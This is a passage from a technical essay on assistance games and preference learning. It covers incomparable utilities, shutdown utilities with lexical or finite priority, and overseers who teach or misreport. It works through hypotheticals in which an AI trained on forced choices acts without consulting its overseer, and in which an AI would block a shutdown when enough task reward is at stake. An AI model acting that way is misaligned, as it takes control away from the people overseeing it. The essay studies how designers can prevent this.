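| 5.2 | 9.10 | 8.88 |
| 6.8 | 9.47 | 3.05 |

Between 2.8 and 6.8 she chooses 6.8, which is better on both utilities. Between 5.2 and 6.8 she keeps both, because 6.8 is better on the first utility and 5.2 is better on the second.

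Two rules fit these answers. She might reject an option only if another is better on all utilities, or she might keep only options that are best on at least one. The rules give the same results for pairs but can give different results for larger sets. If we add a compromise worth 9.2 on the first utility and 5 on the second, she would keep it alongside 5.2 and 6.8 under the first rule but drop it under the second, because it is best on neither utility.

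In the simulation, the AI started with a Gaussian process for each utility and learned from 100 choices among 60 options. Benavoli and colleagues report that it recovered both utilities, but only up to changes that preserve the order of the options, as with a single utility. The AI knew in advance that there were two utilities, and its overseer made no errors.

The AI therefore can't tell from her answers that moving from 6.8 to 5.2 lowers the first utility by only 0.37 and raises the second by 5.83. It would need to know this to weigh one utility against the other.

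Drago and colleagues use a model in which a person can still prefer one option when her values conflict. She is more likely to choose an option when its total advantage across all objectives is larger, and more likely to answer "incomparable" when the spread between its advantages is wider. For example, with a conflict sensitivity of 0.5, an indifference parameter of 0.1 and no general tendency to call options incomparable, she would choose 5.2 over 6.8 about 60 per cent of the time and answer "incomparable" about 35 per cent. With a sensitivity of 1, these figures would be 16 and 83 per cent.

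In this model, the AI could not fully learn her objectives even from unlimited, suitably varied data. It can learn the total value of each course of action, but with two objectives it cannot learn which is which or the absolute size of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives predict the same answers, because the answers depend only on the total and the spread. An AI could therefore know how good a route is overall without knowing how safe it is.

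Fitting the model is also harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with at least two objectives, the fitting problem is not convex for any model that meets their basic requirements for the four answers, so a local optimum is not guaranteed to be the best fit. Training can therefore settle on the wrong utilities even when the data would support better ones.

### Why a forced choice can look like a mistake

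Most systems that learn from people's preferences require people to choose between options. In their December paper, Benavoli and colleagues argue that this requirement can make an AI stop deferring to an overseer who has made no mistake.

The argument starts with an overseer who knows both of her utilities and always picks an option that is better on both. Two options conflict if ν₁(x) > ν₁(y) but ν₂(x) < ν₂(y). The paper's printed condition has a sign error that makes x better on both. In the refund example, suppose the inspection is worth 4 more than the refund in money and 3 less in goodwill.

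Next, the system accepts only one answer, so she has to weigh money against goodwill. Benavoli and colleagues assume that she gives money a weight w and goodwill a weight 1 − w. The inspection's advantage is then

4w − 3(1 − w) = 7w − 3,

and she chooses it whenever w is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

The crucial premise is that w varies from one decision to the next. If it has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses the inspection about 76 per cent of the time. In general, let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be an option's advantages on the two utilities, t the mean weight and κ its standard deviation. The probability that she chooses the option is approximately

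Φ((tΔ₁ + (1 − t)Δ₂) / (κ|Δ₁ − Δ₂|)).

This has the same form as the probability for an overseer with choice noise, except that the apparent noise depends on the pair. In the example, the average advantage is 0.5 and the apparent noise is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7. If the inspection were better by 0.5 on both utilities, its average advantage would still be 0.5, but she would choose it every time.

The AI, however, assumes that the overseer has a single utility and makes random errors, so it treats the 24 per cent of her choices that favour the refund as mistakes. If it is certain that the inspection is better by 0.5, acting is worth 0.5 and deferring is worth only 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. So, without consulting the overseer, it asks the customer to return the product.

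Whether this is wrong depends on why her weight varies. If 0.5 is the weight she would endorse on reflection and the variation is only a passing mood, her choices for the refund are mistakes by her own standard. Benavoli and colleagues describe her as intending to use the mean weight. But if the weight changes for a good reason, for instance because the shop is short of cash at the end of the month, the AI can learn from her answer which weight applies now. Deferring is then worth 0.60, the average of 7w − 3 with negative values replaced by 0, and the AI should ask. Both explanations predict the same 76 per cent, so the AI cannot tell from the frequency of her answers which is true. If no weight is correct, neither figure measures what she would lose.

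An AI that was certain of the overseer's utilities would gain nothing by deferring to her, even if she made no errors. The forced choice turns this tie between deferring and acting into a loss from deferring. An uncertain AI may still defer, so the argument doesn't show that every system trained on forced choices will avoid supervision.

### When options remain unranked

Benavoli and colleagues address this problem by letting the overseer say that options are incomparable. Each of the AI's payoffs is then a list with one number for each utility. If the AI defers, the overseer accepts its proposal only if it is better than the status quo on every utility, and otherwise keeps the status quo. They claim that if she makes no errors, no other action can be better on every utility at once than deferring.

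This is not true in general. Suppose the proposal changes her two utilities by either (10, −1) or (−1, 10), with equal probability. In both cases her values conflict, so she keeps the status quo and gains (0, 0). If the AI acts without asking, the expected gain is (4.5, 4.5). The proof applies Jensen's inequality to each utility separately, which assumes she can get the larger value on every utility, but she has to pick one option for both. The claim also fails with the normal distributions the paper uses. If the two gains are independent, each with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the expected gain on each utility is 1 from acting and about 0.91 from deferring.

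Unranked options can also leave the AI without guidance. Benavoli and colleagues say that when no action is better on all utilities, the AI remains undecided and does nothing. But doing nothing keeps the status quo, so the AI in effect picks one of the options it could not rank. Conflicts also become more common as the number of utilities grows. If two options have independent random scores on each utility, the chance that one of them is better on every utility is 1 in 2 with two utilities, 1 in 16 with five and 1 in 512 with ten.

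Allowing the AI to move freely between unranked options could also leave it with a worse option than it started with. It could switch from 6.8 to 5.2, and from there to an option worth 9.2 and 3.0. Each switch is between options she would not rank, but the last option is worse than 6.8 on both utilities. The AI could avoid this by never switching to an option that is worse than one it has already given up. It would still need a way to choose among the remaining options, and asking her again won't help if she gives the same answer.

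### A shutdown instruction above every task

In the earlier shutdown example, the AI went wrong because its dataset left out the overseer's orders, which change whether she prefers it to shut down or keep running. Benavoli and colleagues therefore include her orders in her message, alongside the preference dataset. Each outcome now includes both whether the AI shuts down and what happens to the task.

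The goal is an AI that never blocks a shutdown the overseer has ordered and never causes one she hasn't. Another goal is for her preferences about shutdown to be independent of her preferences about the task, as with an emergency stop. The value of an outcome is then the sum of a shutdown value and a task value.

A fixed shutdown value cannot meet all these requirements. Suppose task values range from 0 to 10. Shutting down must be worth over 10 more than continuing to guarantee that the AI obeys when the overseer orders a shutdown, but over 10 less to guarantee that it doesn't shut itself down when she wants it running. The value therefore has to depend on her instruction. For example, the AI could receive a bonus of 15 for being in whichever state she has asked for.

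This bonus is large enough for one task but not for several. If the AI could gain 10 on each of three tasks by blocking a shutdown, it would gain 30 and lose only 15. Its designers could raise the bonus, but a long enough series of tasks would outweigh any finite bonus. With an infinite bonus, the AI could not tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 5.

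Benavoli and colleagues give the instruction lexical priority, which avoids both problems because the two values stay separate and the task value is used only to break ties.

| Overseer's instruction | AI keeps running | AI shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| Keep running | (1, task value) | (0, task value) |
| Shut down | (0, task value) | (1, task value) |

Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean, because no number of task gains can make up for one act of disobedience. Benavoli and colleagues suggest similar levels for language models, with system instructions ranked above users' requests. They assume that when the AI defers, the overseer's errors affect only the task value, since an instruction to shut down is simple enough for her to get right.

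The rule against causing a shutdown may be too strict. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops it because it may be good for an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. The paper also requires the AI to shut down only in specified circumstances. An AI with Benavoli and colleagues' ranking would put staying on first if its last instruction was to keep running, even if it found a dangerous fault in itself.

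Absolute priority has another problem when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an AI that must not kill and is asked to drive to fetch a coffee. Every drive carries some risk of killing someone, so a strict reading of the rule would forbid the trip. The same problem can arise with shutdown. Suppose one plan completes the task with a one-in-a-billion chance of missing a shutdown signal, and a second plan achieves nothing but halves that chance. If the AI ranks plans first by their probability of obedience, it must choose the second plan.

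Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown instruction is clearer than a rule against killing, and that people can prepare for a shutdown, as when a qualified pilot takes over from an autopilot. Such preparation makes shutting down safer, but it doesn't tell the AI how to compare tiny chances of failing to shut down. This problem doesn't arise in their model because the AI's action determines with certainty whether it shuts down. Designers could tell the AI to ignore risks below one in a million, but a thousand tasks just under that limit would together carry a risk of nearly one in a thousand.

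*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses large but finite weights instead. The AI receives separate rewards for deferring, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. The task reward must stay between −B and B. If B is 10 and the task has a weight of 1, weights of 43, 23, 22 and 21 on the other four rewards can be enough. Nayebi proves that in a one-round game such an AI waits for the human whenever it can, no matter how confident it is or how often she errs. The human is guaranteed to benefit on average only under further conditions, one of which is that she stops every action she expects to be worse than stopping.

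With finite weights, a negligible risk no longer overrides everything else, but the AI may accept a substantial one. In the shutdown example, a bonus of 15 prevents the AI from choosing a plan that gains 10 on the task but is certain to involve disobedience. If the plan involves disobedience only with probability p, the expected loss is 15p, so the AI will accept any p below two thirds. To keep p below one in a million, the bonus would have to be 10 million.

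## Literal and teaching messages when both want the same outcome

In most of the models so far, the overseer's utilities and errors determine which dataset she sends. If she can choose the dataset, she might send one that misstates her preferences because she expects a better result from it. Benavoli and colleagues claim that in an assistance game she has no incentive to deceive the AI in this way because, according to their proposition, the literal message, which they call the honest message, is always best for her.

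The argument for the proposition is that the AI is trying to maximise the overseer's payoff. In the basic model the proposition is trivially true, because each type of overseer can send only one message. When she can choose between messages, the argument has a gap, because the AI doesn't know her type and so maximises the average payoff of all the types that would send the same message. An overseer who is unlike the others in that group may do better by sending a message that places her in a different one.

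### An overseer who gains by misreporting

Suppose the overseer's dataset contains a single comparison. When a customer says a product is defective, she can ask for a photograph of the defect or take the customer's word for it. The proposal is again the inspection, and the status quo is the immediate refund, worth 0 to every type. There are three types of overseer, and none of them makes errors:

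| Type | Probability | Prefers | Value of the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | photograph | +1 |
| B | 0.3 | customer's word | −1 |
| C | 0.2 | photograph | −1 |

Type A likes evidence of any kind. Type C likes photographs because they are quick, but thinks shipping a product back is too much trouble.

Suppose the AI cannot defer and expects literal reports. If the overseer reports that she prefers the photograph, she is type A with probability 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and type C with probability 0.29. The proposal is worth (0.5 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.43 on average, so the AI carries it out. If she reports that she prefers the customer's word, she must be type B, and the AI keeps the status quo. The expected payoff over all three types is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

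If type C reports literally that she prefers the customer's word, the AI keeps the status quo and she gets 0, which is 1 less than another message would get her. This happens even though the AI's only aim is to serve her.

Her false report leads to a better equilibrium. Type A reports the photograph, types B and C both report the customer's word, and the AI knows this. After "photograph", the AI is certain she is type A and carries out the proposal. After "customer's word", it gives type B a probability of 0.6 and type C 0.4, and keeps the status quo. No type gains by switching messages, and the expected payoff rises to 0.5, the highest possible. The AI doesn't need to tell B from C because both want the same action.

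If the AI expects literal reports, type C deceives it, because her message makes it certain that she is type B. In the new equilibrium, the same message doesn't deceive the AI. The AI knows that some overseers who send it prefer photographs, so its posterior is correct. The message now serves as a request to leave the refund alone rather than a report about photographs.

Overseers like type C need not be rare. A Gaussian process prior could imply that the overseer's preference between the two kinds of evidence and her preference between the proposal and the status quo are jointly normal with mean zero and a correlation of 0.5. The two preferences would then have opposite signs for one overseer in three, and each of them would gain by reversing her report to an AI that reads it literally and cannot defer.

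However, type C can only tailor her report if she knows what the AI will use it for. In this example she knows the proposal in advance, but Benavoli and colleagues assume that the AI suggests options she couldn't have identified herself. The AI may also reuse her report. Suppose it will handle the next complaint by either asking for a photograph or taking the customer's word, and she values asking for the photograph by d more. Misreporting then gains her 1 on the proposal and loses her d on the next complaint, so she reports literally if d is greater than 1. The more decisions depend on a dataset, and the less she knows about them, the riskier it is for her to misreport.

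### When deferring restores the claim

The claim holds again if the AI can defer without penalty to an overseer who makes no errors. After a report of "photograph", deferring is worth 0.71, because type A accepts the proposal and type C stops it. Acting is worth only 0.43, so the AI defers. Type C now gets 0 whichever message she sends, so she has no reason to misreport.

The same reasoning works for any number of types. If the AI defers, every type gets the better of the two options, and no action can give her more. If the AI chooses another action because it is equally good on average, that action must also give every type who sent the message her better option, except types with probability zero. An overseer who reports literally therefore already gets the most she can, though other messages may do equally well.

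This result fails if replying lowers the overseer's payoff even slightly. Suppose answering the AI's question lowers it by 0.1. The AI still defers after "photograph", as it would for any reduction below 0.29. Type C then gets −0.1 if she reports literally and 0 if she falsely reports that she prefers the customer's word, because the AI doesn't ask after that report. Once the AI knows that type C does this, type A benefits too, because "photograph" identifies her with certainty and the AI carries out the proposal without asking her.

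### Overseers who expect to make mistakes

Benavoli and colleagues make an exception for an overseer with choice noise who knows in advance which option she will pick. Suppose the proposal is worth 1 more to her than the status quo, but she knows that she would stop it by mistake if the AI deferred to her. They say that her best message is one that leads the AI to wrongly estimate that the status quo is better.

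This is her best message only if we judge the result by her mistaken choice. The model's payoffs are the true utility of the option she gets. By that measure, the recommended message gives her 0, while a message that made the AI confident enough to carry out the proposal without asking would give her 1. So the claim has an exception, but in that case she does better by exaggerating her real preference than by hiding it.

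Benavoli and colleagues expect the exception to disappear if the players interact repeatedly after one initial message, because a dataset designed around one error would mislead the AI later. They leave the proof to future work. Repetition may not be enough, because an overseer can have a reason to exaggerate even when she foresees no particular error. If the proposal is better by 1 and σ is 0.5, she stops it by mistake 8 per cent of the time, so she loses 0.08 on average whenever the AI asks. She knows that the proposal is better and the AI does not, so she would like to make the AI surer of this than a literal dataset would. But an exaggerated dataset could also make the AI too sure about other proposals, and an AI that expected exaggeration would discount the dataset.

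### When the best demonstration is not the best performance

In these examples the overseer changes a report, but she can also teach the AI by changing what she does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a person making coffee while a robot watches. Making it as efficiently as possible doesn't teach the robot well. She would teach it better by showing it where the spare coffee is and explaining what happens if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

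They also describe a small game in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1 and only the human knows θ. She acts first and makes two items in any combination. The robot sees what she made and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

If the human ignores the robot, she makes two paperclips when θ is above 1/2 and two staples when it is below. The robot learns only which item she prefers and makes 90 of that item. But when θ is between 4/9 and 5/9, she would rather have 50 of each. At θ = 0.52, 90 paperclips are worth 46.8 to her, while 50 of each are worth 50.

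She can get the robot to make the mixture by making one of each item herself. One of each is worth 1 to her, compared with 1.04 for two paperclips, so she gives up 0.04 and gains 3.2 from the robot's response. Her total rises from 47.84 to 51. The robot doesn't need to know that she is teaching it. If it assumes that she is making what she likes best, it infers from one of each that she values the two items equally, and it responds with 50 of each.

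Over both phases, the human should make one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. If all values of θ are equally likely, this applies to 11 per cent of humans, who gain 2.5 each on average. The average over all humans rises only from 69 to 69.27. Teaching adds little in this game because the robot can already learn what it needs to know about most people from two items of the same kind.

In a second example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot learns which parts of a grid a person values. An expert who goes straight to the best location teaches the robot where that location is and little else. A demonstration that visits several good locations earns less reward but gives the robot a better estimate of the values across the whole grid. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect people to depart from expert performance when they want a robot to learn.

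In this game, the human teaches the robot only as far as it improves the final result, unlike in a game that rewards her for how much the robot learns. So she wouldn't spend effort distinguishing two goals that call for the same action.

Teaching well can also be hard. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey of how robots learn from demonstrations, points out that a person may find it easier to perform a task near-optimally than to teach it optimally. A teacher has to think about both the task and how the robot learns.

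### What an unsent message reveals

An AI that knows its overseer is choosing her message can learn from the messages she did not send. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, explains this with a guessing game. Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, each equally likely, and wants Bob to work out which. She can say only "My object is round", "My object is red" or "This is not a pipe".

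Bob could begin by considering only which objects each statement is true of. "Round" is true only of the circle. "Red" is true of the triangle and the circle, so he gives each a probability of one half. "Not a pipe" is true of all three, so he gives each a probability of one third.

He can then ask which statement Alice would have chosen for each object if she expected him to interpret it that way. For the circle, she would say "round", which identifies it with certainty. For the triangle, she would say "red", since that gives him a one-half chance of guessing correctly instead of one third. For the square, the only true statement is "not a pipe". So "red" must mean the triangle and "not a pipe" must mean the square.

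| Alice's statement | Bob's literal reading | Bob's reading after one step |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | circle | circle |
| "My object is red" | triangle ½, circle ½ | triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | ⅓ each | square |

In symbols, if P₀(X | m) is the literal probability of object X after message m, each further reading is

Pₖ₊₁(X | m) ∝ P₀(X | m) × [m maximises Pₖ(X | ·)],

where the bracket is 1 if m is one of the messages that give X the highest probability under the previous reading, and 0 otherwise. Bob starts from P₀ at every step so that he doesn't count the same evidence twice. In this game a second step changes nothing, so he can stop.

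The AI can draw the same kind of inference from a preference dataset if the overseer chooses which comparisons to include. Suppose the overseer in the refund example can report only one comparison, and chooses between the one about photographs and a direct comparison of the inspection with the refund. A type C overseer would report that she prefers the refund. If the AI receives "photograph" instead, it can rule out type C, because she had a better message available. The likelihood in Benavoli and colleagues' model omits this evidence because it gives the probability of each answer but treats the choice of questions as fixed.

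### Teaching a robot to cook

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) extends this reasoning to tasks with many steps. The human in its model teaches but makes some errors. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the payoff the two players can expect after that action and β measures how rational she is. If β is 0, she acts at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

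Q, the value of the human's action, depends on what the robot will believe after seeing it, because a robot with a better idea of her goal will be more helpful. That belief depends in turn on how likely she was to take the action for each possible goal. Fisac and colleagues therefore look for action probabilities and beliefs that are consistent with each other, working backwards from the last step of the task. The human teaches only because it improves the expected result.

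In one example, a human wants to make soup, but the robot believes she wants salad. Both recipes need tomatoes and toasted bread, and only the salad needs spinach. In the second turn, the human waits. A robot that expects her to teach infers that she wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added spinach. A robot using the standard method assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal, and fails to work out what she wants. She takes the same actions in both cases, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from how the robot interprets them.

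They then calculated how often the two would cook the right dish out of four if the robot started with no idea which one the human wanted. In the standard version, the human acts as an expert who ignores what the robot will infer. In the teaching version, the human takes the robot's inferences into account. In both versions, the robot expects the human to act this way.

| Human's rationality | Standard | Teaching |
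|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| Perfect | 71% | 100% |

A teaching human with a moderate error rate (β = 2.5) does about as well as a perfectly rational one who doesn't teach. At β = 1, her actions are so random that teaching makes little difference. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap for cooking games with different numbers of recipes. A human and robot who use the best pair of strategies make the right recipe every time, while the standard method fails up to half the time. In the standard method, the human picks at random among the ingredients her recipe allows, which narrows down the recipes but may not identify one.

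These calculations use models of humans, and the robot always knows which kind of human it is dealing with. They show how much teaching could achieve if people did it and robots expected it, but not whether people do it or what happens if the robot expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching.

### Which misreading costs more

A comment on *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* points to two relevant papers. *Showing versus Doing*, by Ho and colleagues, found that people behave differently when asked to teach a behaviour than when asked to demonstrate it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, by Milli and Dragan (2019), tested whether a robot benefits from assuming that people teach, and found that the literal assumption is more robust. The commenter suggests this is because a robot expecting a teacher rules out possibilities that people do sometimes consider.

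The refund example shows how this can happen. Suppose again that replying lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.1. An AI that expects literal reports defers after "photograph", because the overseer might be type C. An AI that expects teaching thinks she must be type A and carries out the proposal. The table gives the expected payoff for each combination.

| | AI expects literal reports | AI expects teaching |
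|---|---|---|
| Overseer reports literally | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Overseer teaches | 0.45 | 0.50 |

If the AI takes a teacher's message literally, it asks type A an unnecessary question, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.05. If it mistakes a literal reporter for a teacher, it carries out a proposal that type C would have stopped, which lowers the expected payoff by 0.13. An AI that is unsure which kind of overseer it has should therefore treat the message as teaching only if it thinks the overseer is more than 72 per cent likely to be a teacher.

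Part of this result holds in every game where the players share a payoff. Let L be the literal strategy and R the AI's best reply to it. Let T be the overseer's best reply to R, which is to teach an AI that reads her literally, and let R′ be the AI's best reply to T. If U is the expected payoff, then

U(T, R) ≥ U(L, R) ≥ U(L, R′).

The left inequality holds because the teacher's strategy T is a best response to the literal reader R, and the right one holds because R is a best response to the literal reporter L. So the players always do at least as well when the AI reads a teacher literally as when it reads a literal reporter as a teacher.

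The inequalities compare final payoffs, and do not show that the AI loses less by reading a teaching overseer literally than by treating literal reports as teaching. If teaching conveys far more than literal reports, an AI that always read people literally could miss a large benefit. The left inequality also requires the overseer to teach well. An overseer who misjudges how the AI will interpret her could do worse by trying to teach than by reporting her choices as they are.

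Expecting teaching can make Bob overconfident without changing his guess. Suppose Alice picks at random among the true statements instead of trying to be informative. When she says "red", she has the triangle with probability 0.6 and the circle with probability 0.4. Bob guesses the triangle whether he expects teaching or knows how she picks. But if he expects teaching, he is certain of the triangle, so he would see no reason to ask a question before guessing, even if he could. If he knows how she picks, he would see a reason to ask, because he knows that he may well be wrong.

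### Settling on one equilibrium

Teaching works only if both sides use the same code, but more than one code may work, as with the mirror-image equilibrium in the small game. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a human presses a blue or a red button to ask a robot for a blue or a red object. Either pairing of buttons with objects works if both players expect it.

Fisac and colleagues point out that people often solve such problems by converging on an option that stands out, which the economist Thomas Schelling called a focal point. The literal meaning of a message is an obvious candidate for a focal point, and Bob's step-by-step reasoning starts from that meaning. If one player reasons this way and the other knows it, both will end up with the same code.

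Without this starting point, Bob and Alice could settle on something worse. Suppose Bob takes "red" to mean the circle. If Alice has the triangle, she should then say "not a pipe", which she also says for the square. Bob's reading of "red" is correct, since she says it only about the circle, but he can identify her object only two thirds of the time. Everything Alice says is true, and neither player can improve the result alone.

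Starting from the literal meaning doesn't always lead to the best code either. Suppose the probabilities of types A, B and C are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the AI cannot defer. If everyone reports literally, type C outnumbers type A among those who report "photograph", so the AI keeps the status quo after either message and every type gets 0. If type C reported "customer's word" instead, the AI could carry out the proposal for type A, and the expected payoff would rise to 0.3. But type C gets 0 either way, so she has no reason of her own to switch. An overseer would choose the better code if she picked her strategy before learning her type, but she might never think of it if she already knew she was type C.

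People also don't reason through many steps about how others will interpret them. *Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* therefore suggests that an AI should use a rough model of how people choose their words, instead of assuming that they choose perfectly. A model close enough to the truth might let the AI correct its remaining errors, even errors in its own program, by treating the program as another message about what its designers wanted. The post acknowledges that this would still require a good enough model of people and a way to specify what the AI should learn about, neither of which exists yet. A commenter adds that if the AI may revise every assumption, it has no fixed assumption to rely on when the starting model is too far from the truth.

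### When the human cannot see what the AI believes

A teacher needs to know what her student already believes. In the soup example, the human waits because she knows the robot expects salad. Fisac and colleagues assume that the human can calculate the robot's belief or infer it from the robot's behaviour. They treat any misjudgement of that belief as part of the random error in her actions.

*Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption, so the human has to estimate the robot's belief. She does this with a particle filter, starting with 100 guesses. After each step, she updates every guess as the robot would update its own belief. She then gives more weight to the guesses that best predicted the robot's latest action, and draws a new set of 100 in proportion to these weights.

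Li and colleagues simulated this human in a cooking game and in a game of collecting rewards on a grid, and compared their method with three others. One of these used a human who made random errors and did not estimate the robot's belief. In the cooking game, the new method gave the robot the most confidence in the human's true preferences and, in the larger versions, the highest reward. The robot's estimate of her preferences was also the most accurate with this method in the grid game.

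They then ran the cooking game for 500 steps at different levels of human rationality (β). At β = 0.5, the human's actions were too random for the robot to learn from, and her estimate of the robot's belief never settled on its actual belief. At β = 1 her estimate took about 260 steps to settle on it, at β = 5 about 140, and at β = 10 about 80. Even when her estimate was correct, the robot's belief about what she wanted could be wrong.

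The robot learned her preferences less well at β = 10 than at β = 5. This is surprising because success rose steadily with rationality in the calculations by Fisac and colleagues. Li and colleagues suggest that very rational people choose fewer instructive actions, but they averaged each result over only ten runs, so the difference may not be reliable.

Their robot also still interprets the human's actions as if she knew its belief exactly. They justify this by assuming that her estimate will eventually be right, but the estimate may be far off early in the interaction, and the robot can then misread what she is trying to teach. Every human in the experiments was a simulation running the same method, so the results can't show how well real people estimate what a robot believes.

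An overseer who sends a preference dataset is in a harder position than the human in these games. The AI doesn't act until she has finished, so she can't estimate its belief from its actions. If it made a proposal after every few comparisons, she could infer something about what it had concluded so far.

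## Misreported preferences when the AI serves other aims or other people

An overseer who misreports to an AI that shares her aims is trying to get a result that the AI would also choose if it knew her type. When their aims differ, the AI has a reason to discount her reports, which gives her a reason to exaggerate. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information the sender can still convey in this situation in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). The sender's messages are cheap talk, as in the refund example, but the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does.

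### How much a biased AI can learn

Suppose the overseer wants her AI to check customers' claims with a level of caution between 0 and 1. At 0 it believes every customer, and at 1 it checks everything it can. The company that provides the AI pays for the computing time, so it has built the AI to aim for a level 0.1 below the one she wants. Only she knows the level she wants, x, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the AI adopts level a and its bias is b, then

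overseer's loss = (a − x)², AI's loss = (a − (x − b))².

Crawford and Sobel place the receiver's ideal action at t and the sender's at t + b, which is the same game with the actions shifted by b.

An exact report cannot work. Suppose an overseer wants 0.5, and the AI would believe her report but subtract 0.1 from it. She would then report 0.6 to get 0.5. An AI that expected this would subtract 0.2, so she would report 0.7, and so on.

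A vague report can work. Suppose overseers who want less than some cut c report "low" and the others report "high". With squared losses, the AI's best level is the average x in the group minus its bias. It therefore adopts c/2 − b after "low" and (1 + c)/2 − b after "high". An overseer who wants exactly c must find these two levels equally far from her ideal, or people near the cut would switch messages:

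c − (c/2 − b) = (1 + c)/2 − b − c, so c = 1/2 − 2b.

With a bias of 0.1, the cut between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. The AI adopts 0.05 after "low" and 0.55 after "high". For an overseer who wants 0.3, both are off by 0.25.

The same calculation at every cut shows that each group must be 4b wider than the one below it. With a bias of 0.1, a second group would be at least 0.4 wide and a third at least 0.8, which together exceed the whole scale, so at most two messages can carry different meanings. With a bias of 0.25 or more, a second group would be at least 1 wide, leaving no room for the first, so no message carries any meaning and the AI always adopts the same level.

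| Bias | Different meanings | Cuts | AI's average loss | AI's loss if she sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.016 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.25 | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0.063 |

These are the most informative equilibria. Babbling is always an equilibrium too.

Even if the overseer can send a longer message, such as any dataset of thirty comparisons, without penalty, a bias of 0.1 still leaves only two levels that the AI might adopt. She loses more from the vagueness than from the bias. If the AI knew x, it would adopt x − 0.1 and she would lose 0.01, but in the two-message equilibrium she loses 0.041 on average. She would be better off if she could commit to reporting x exactly, but she has no way to do so.

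The last column of the table shows why a selfish AI might defer. If it lets the overseer set the level, the result is b higher than the AI wants, but it fits her situation. In this model, the AI loses less this way than by setting the level itself for every bias below about 0.29. This reason differs from the one in the off-switch game, where the AI wanted what she wanted.

### Three people and one AI

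An AI's aim can also differ from each overseer's because it serves several of them. Suppose three employees share the AI, and their ideal levels of caution are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If all three report truthfully and the AI averages their reports, it adopts a level of 0.533. The third employee can report 1 instead of 0.9, which raises the average to 0.567, closer to her ideal.

The first employee has the opposite incentive and will report 0. The reports are then 0, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.5, and nobody can gain by changing her report. The two exaggerations nearly cancel out, but they leave the AI with false beliefs about what both people want, which could mislead it in later decisions.

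If the AI takes the median instead, it adopts 0.5. The third employee gains nothing by reporting 1, because the middle report is still 0.5, and reporting less than 0.5 would move the median further from her ideal. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the first employee, and the second already has the level she wants.

The median ignores how far away the other reports are, which can substantially increase the total loss. With ideal levels of 0, 0 and 0.9, the median is 0 whatever the third employee reports. The sum of the three squared losses is then 0.81, compared with 0.54 under honest averaging. In the original example the difference is tiny, 0.250 against 0.247.

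### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite limit

The median works because caution lies on a line and each employee likes a level less the further it moves from her ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Without a restriction of this kind, a theorem by Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) leaves almost no room for honest reporting. It concerns rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and select one option. Suppose that

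- at least three different options can win, depending on the rankings,
- people may rank the options in any order,
- the rule does not use chance, and
- nobody can ever gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

Then the rule is a dictatorship, in which the same person's favourite always wins. A rule that meets the last condition is called strategyproof. The median avoids the theorem by breaking the second condition, and a majority vote between two options by breaking the first. Gibbard extended the result in 1978 to rules that use chance. In essence, a strategyproof rule of this kind can only choose at random between rules in which one person decides and rules that allow just two outcomes.

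*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) applies the 1978 theorem to assistance games with several humans. Each human has her own reward function and shows the robot one demonstration. The robot then tries to maximise the sum of their rewards. The game is no longer fully cooperative, because each human cares only about her own part of that sum.

The theorem shows that someone could gain by misleading the robot in some situation, but finding the right lie might be too hard in practice. Fickinger and colleagues show that for a common family of learning methods it is easy. These methods describe a demonstration by how much of each feature it contains, and they make the robot match the average over all the demonstrations. A human who wants the robot to end up at her own ideal should therefore demonstrate

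(number of people × her ideal) − (sum of the others' demonstrations),

or the nearest thing she can do. For the third employee this is 3 × 0.9 − 0.7 = 2, so she chooses 1, the highest level available. In a multi-step task the calculation is a least-squares problem, which a computer solves quickly. She does need to know what the others have demonstrated.

### When lying makes extra work

Fickinger and colleagues propose a remedy that uses no payments. If people teach the robot by doing real work, a misleading demonstration also spoils that work. An employee who pretends to want every claim checked has to check all those claims herself. The researchers call a game "collegial" if the humans earn enough of the reward through their own actions. Each human then maximises

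β × (reward from her own demonstration) + (reward from the robot's action),

where β measures how much her own work matters compared with the robot's.

If rewards are whole numbers from 0 to M, a person who gives a dishonest demonstration loses at least β and gains at most M. If β is greater than M, she has no reason to lie, however the demonstrations are combined. The paper defines M as the largest reward for a single step, but for this argument to hold in a task with many steps, M would have to be the largest total reward.

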